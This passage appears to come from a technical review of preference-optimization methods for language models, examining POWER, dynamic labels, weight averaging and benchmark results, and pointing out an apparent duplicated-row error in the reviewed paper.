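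Rashidinejad and Tian say that the improvements are larger with existing data, and attribute this to the greater distribution shift. On HelpSteer2, POWER-DL leads DPO on AlpacaEval by 13.0 points with existing data and by 6.3 with self-generated data. On UltraFeedback the leads are 4.5 and 4.8, so the pattern appears in only one of the two datasets. Most of the 13-point lead comes from POWER itself, since POWER without dynamic labels already leads DPO by 11 points.

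### Adding dynamic labels to POWER

Of the paper's experiments, the comparison between POWER and POWER-DL comes closest to testing the two-type account. Rashidinejad and Tian also ran it with Mistral-7B in the same four settings. POWER-DL scored higher in all 16 comparisons across length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They don't report repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent advantage.

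If dynamic labels work by preventing Type II reward hacking, they should help most where the initial model is far from the data. The average gains point the other way:

| Responses in the data | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 | Gain on Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Self-generated | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The averages don't support the idea that dynamic labels help *because* they counter the initial-data shift, but they don't refute the two-type account either. The initial models in the self-generated settings were much stronger, so they had more performance to lose, and a point gained near the bottom of a scale may not be equivalent to one gained near the middle.

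An experiment with three rounds of training is similarly ambiguous. In each round, the model wrote new responses to another third of the UltraFeedback prompts. POWER-DL's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval was 1.4 points after the first round and 4.2 after the third. If POWER-DL's benefit came mainly from correcting for stale data, its lead should not grow when the data are fresh in every round. The growing lead may also be unrelated to dynamic labels, since Rashidinejad and Tian didn't include plain POWER in the experiment.

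### Mathematics and other abilities

Chat benchmarks measure how much a model improves, but Type II is about what it loses. The paper's results vary most on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The table gives the change from the initial model in percentage points.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, self-generated | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, self-generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
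| *Initial score* | *37.1* | *75.3* | *47.3* | *75.3* |
| DPO | −4.6 | +1.1 | +5.5 | +0.4* |
| DPO with a supervised term | +5.0 | −0.6 | +7.7 | +0.4 |
| IPO | +6.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| χPO | +4.6 | −0.1 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| SimPO | −13.7 | −1.0 | −4.5 | −2.9 |
| ORPO | −21.5 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| CPO | +7.1 | +0.4 | −7.1 | +0.1 |
| POWER | −1.8 | +1.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| POWER-DL | −0.6 | +1.0 | +7.1* | +0.9 |

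*\*From a row that duplicates another method's scores.*

ORPO and CPO are two further methods that don't use the initial model as a reference.

The changes are much larger with existing data, as expected if the initial-data shift matters. The weaker initial models could also explain this, since they had more to learn and what they had already learned was perhaps less robust.

The pattern within each dataset fits Type II poorly. By Proposition 2, DPO, DPO with a supervised term, IPO, χPO and SimPO are all vulnerable to it. On the existing HelpSteer2 data, three of these gained between 4.6 and 6.7 points and two lost, although they all trained on the same labels. Adding a supervised term turned DPO's 4.6-point loss into a 5.0-point gain, the opposite of the term's effect in the Type II example. CPO gained 7.1 points with one dataset and lost 7.1 with the other. Forgetting or a change in answer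 format could explain such differences between methods at least as well as chance errors in the labels.

The UltraFeedback results with existing data also contain an apparent copying error. Rashidinejad and Tian give identical scores on all eight benchmarks for POWER-DL and ROPO, a method designed for noisy labels. The duplication is in both the December 2024 preprint and the published ICLR version. The two models can't be the same, because their AlpacaEval scores are 27.0 and 22.9. DPO and SimPO also have identical scores in this setting on every benchmark except GSM8K. DPO's scores with self-generated UltraFeedback data match those of another method, SPPO, with self-generated HelpSteer2 data.

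Some of the paper's main claims depend on the duplicated row. The paper's largest reported gains for POWER-DL on mathematics (about 7 points), truthfulness (12.8) and instruction-following (about 12) come from that row. If it belongs to ROPO, POWER-DL's real scores in that setting are unknown.

Excluding that row, dynamic labels had a small effect on these benchmarks. On the existing HelpSteer2 data, POWER and POWER-DL are within 0.4 points of each other on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, GSM8K, they differ by 1.2 points, or about 16 of its 1,319 problems, which could be due to chance.

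The effect is clearer with self-generated UltraFeedback data. POWER lost 3.7 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 4.3 on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, while POWER-DL lost 1.8 and 2.4. Rashidinejad and Tian used $\gamma = 0.3$ in this setting and 0.1 in the other three, so it makes sense that the labels limited the model's change most here. But the initial model wrote the responses in this setting. Dynamic labels can evidently preserve abilities, though perhaps by weakening training on every pair.

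A more direct test would be to examine the labels. Finding that they fell mostly on pairs whose recorded preference was wrong, or on pairs unlike the rest of the data, would be good evidence for the proposed mechanism. However, Rashidinejad and Tian report only the scores of the trained models.

### Averaging the weights

Dynamic labels act only on the pairs in the dataset, so they can't directly protect an ability that no pair involves. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied a cruder remedy that applies to every ability. They average the parameters of the initial and final models:

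$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\hat\theta$$

A developer chooses $a$ between 0 and 1 after training has finished, so trying several values is cheap.

They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then on its own best responses, as scored by a reward model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined. They compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank updates (which train only a small set of added parameters) and distillation from the initial model. All of these reduced the declines but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others over a range of settings.

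It also did better on two of three benchmarks than mixing in pretraining text, even when there was four times as much of that text as preference-training data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this amount, about 0.01% of the original pretraining text, covers too little of what the model learned in pretraining.

Averaging only the lower layers of the network improved both the reward and the other abilities. The researchers' explanation is that different tasks share basic features in those layers, such as representations of words, and that the two models have learned partly different features. They then developed a version that gives each part of the network its own averaging ratio, and extended the tests to DPO and Mistral-7B.

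Averaging treats well-covered and poorly covered responses the same. Going halfway between the initial model and POWER's final model gives a true reward of 0.45 in both the Type II example, where it recovers about half of the loss, and Instance 1 of the Type I example, where it forgoes about half of the improvement. But averaging doesn't depend on why an ability declined, so it can help with forgetting, which better labels would not prevent.

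### Using the initial model as the baseline

Another option is to use the initial model as the baseline policy $\pi'$ in POWER's adversarial objective, instead of the chosen responses that Rashidinejad and Tian use. The adversary then searches for a plausible reward under which the new model does badly compared with the initial one.

Whether this prevents losses depends on the concentrability coefficient in Theorem 1. Writing $\Delta_r(y, y') = r(x, y) - r(x, y')$, their Definition 2 is

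$$C^\pi_\mu = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \pi'}\big[\Delta_{r^*}(y, y') - \Delta_r(y, y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}(y, y') - \Delta_r(y, y'))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

Now let both the baseline and the competing policy $\pi$ be the initial model. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, their expected rewards cancel, and the numerator is zero for every $r$. The coefficient is zero however badly the data cover the initial model. Rashidinejad and Tian don't draw this conclusion, but substituting it into their theorem gives

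$$J(\hat\pi) \;\gtrsim\; J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big(\tilde R^2\,\iota + \log(L|\mathcal V|)\Big)$$

So the guarantee almost rules out doing worse than the initial model. The possible loss shrinks as the dataset grows, even if the new comparisons never include the initial model's usual answers. Part of it arises because the objective also rewards entropy, so the model may give slightly worse but more varied answers. Replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty would remove that part, since the penalty is zero for the initial model. In the proof, the other part is at most $3\iota/(\eta N)$, so a larger $\eta$ reduces the possible loss but makes the model learn less. ARMOR avoids both parts because it considers only rewards that fit the data well enough and has no entropy term. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that guaranteeing an improvement with ARMOR requires the data to cover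 the initial model, and the same is true here.

In practice, the change means that the supervised term trains on responses sampled from the initial model. These need no labels. In the small examples, the term pushes $\theta(3)$ in proportion to

$$\eta\,\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(3) - \pi(3)\big]$$

which is zero at the start and grows as the model moves away. Comparisons that make up much less than a share $\eta$ of the data can barely overcome this pull, while common ones can. This is the behavior that dynamic labels were meant to produce, and here it doesn't conflict with the supervised term.

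The table compares the expected true reward under each method when the stray label is wrong, with $N = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$ where they apply. As before, the oracle supplies the values for options 1 and 2.

| Method | Type I example, Instance 1 | Type II example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial model | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| POWER | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Dynamic labels without a supervised term | 0.42 | 0.57 |
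| POWER-DL, trained until it settles | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Halfway between the initial model and POWER | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| POWER with the initial model as baseline | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The last method keeps nearly all of the initial model's ability in the Type II example and improves on the initial model in the Type I example. Its Type I result falls short of 0.58 because it also preserves the initial model's tendency to give the bad option. These are calculations for three options, and Rashidinejad and Tian didn't try this baseline on a language model. A language model's own samples also include its mistakes, and the supervised term would reinforce those mistakes wherever there are too few comparisons to correct them.
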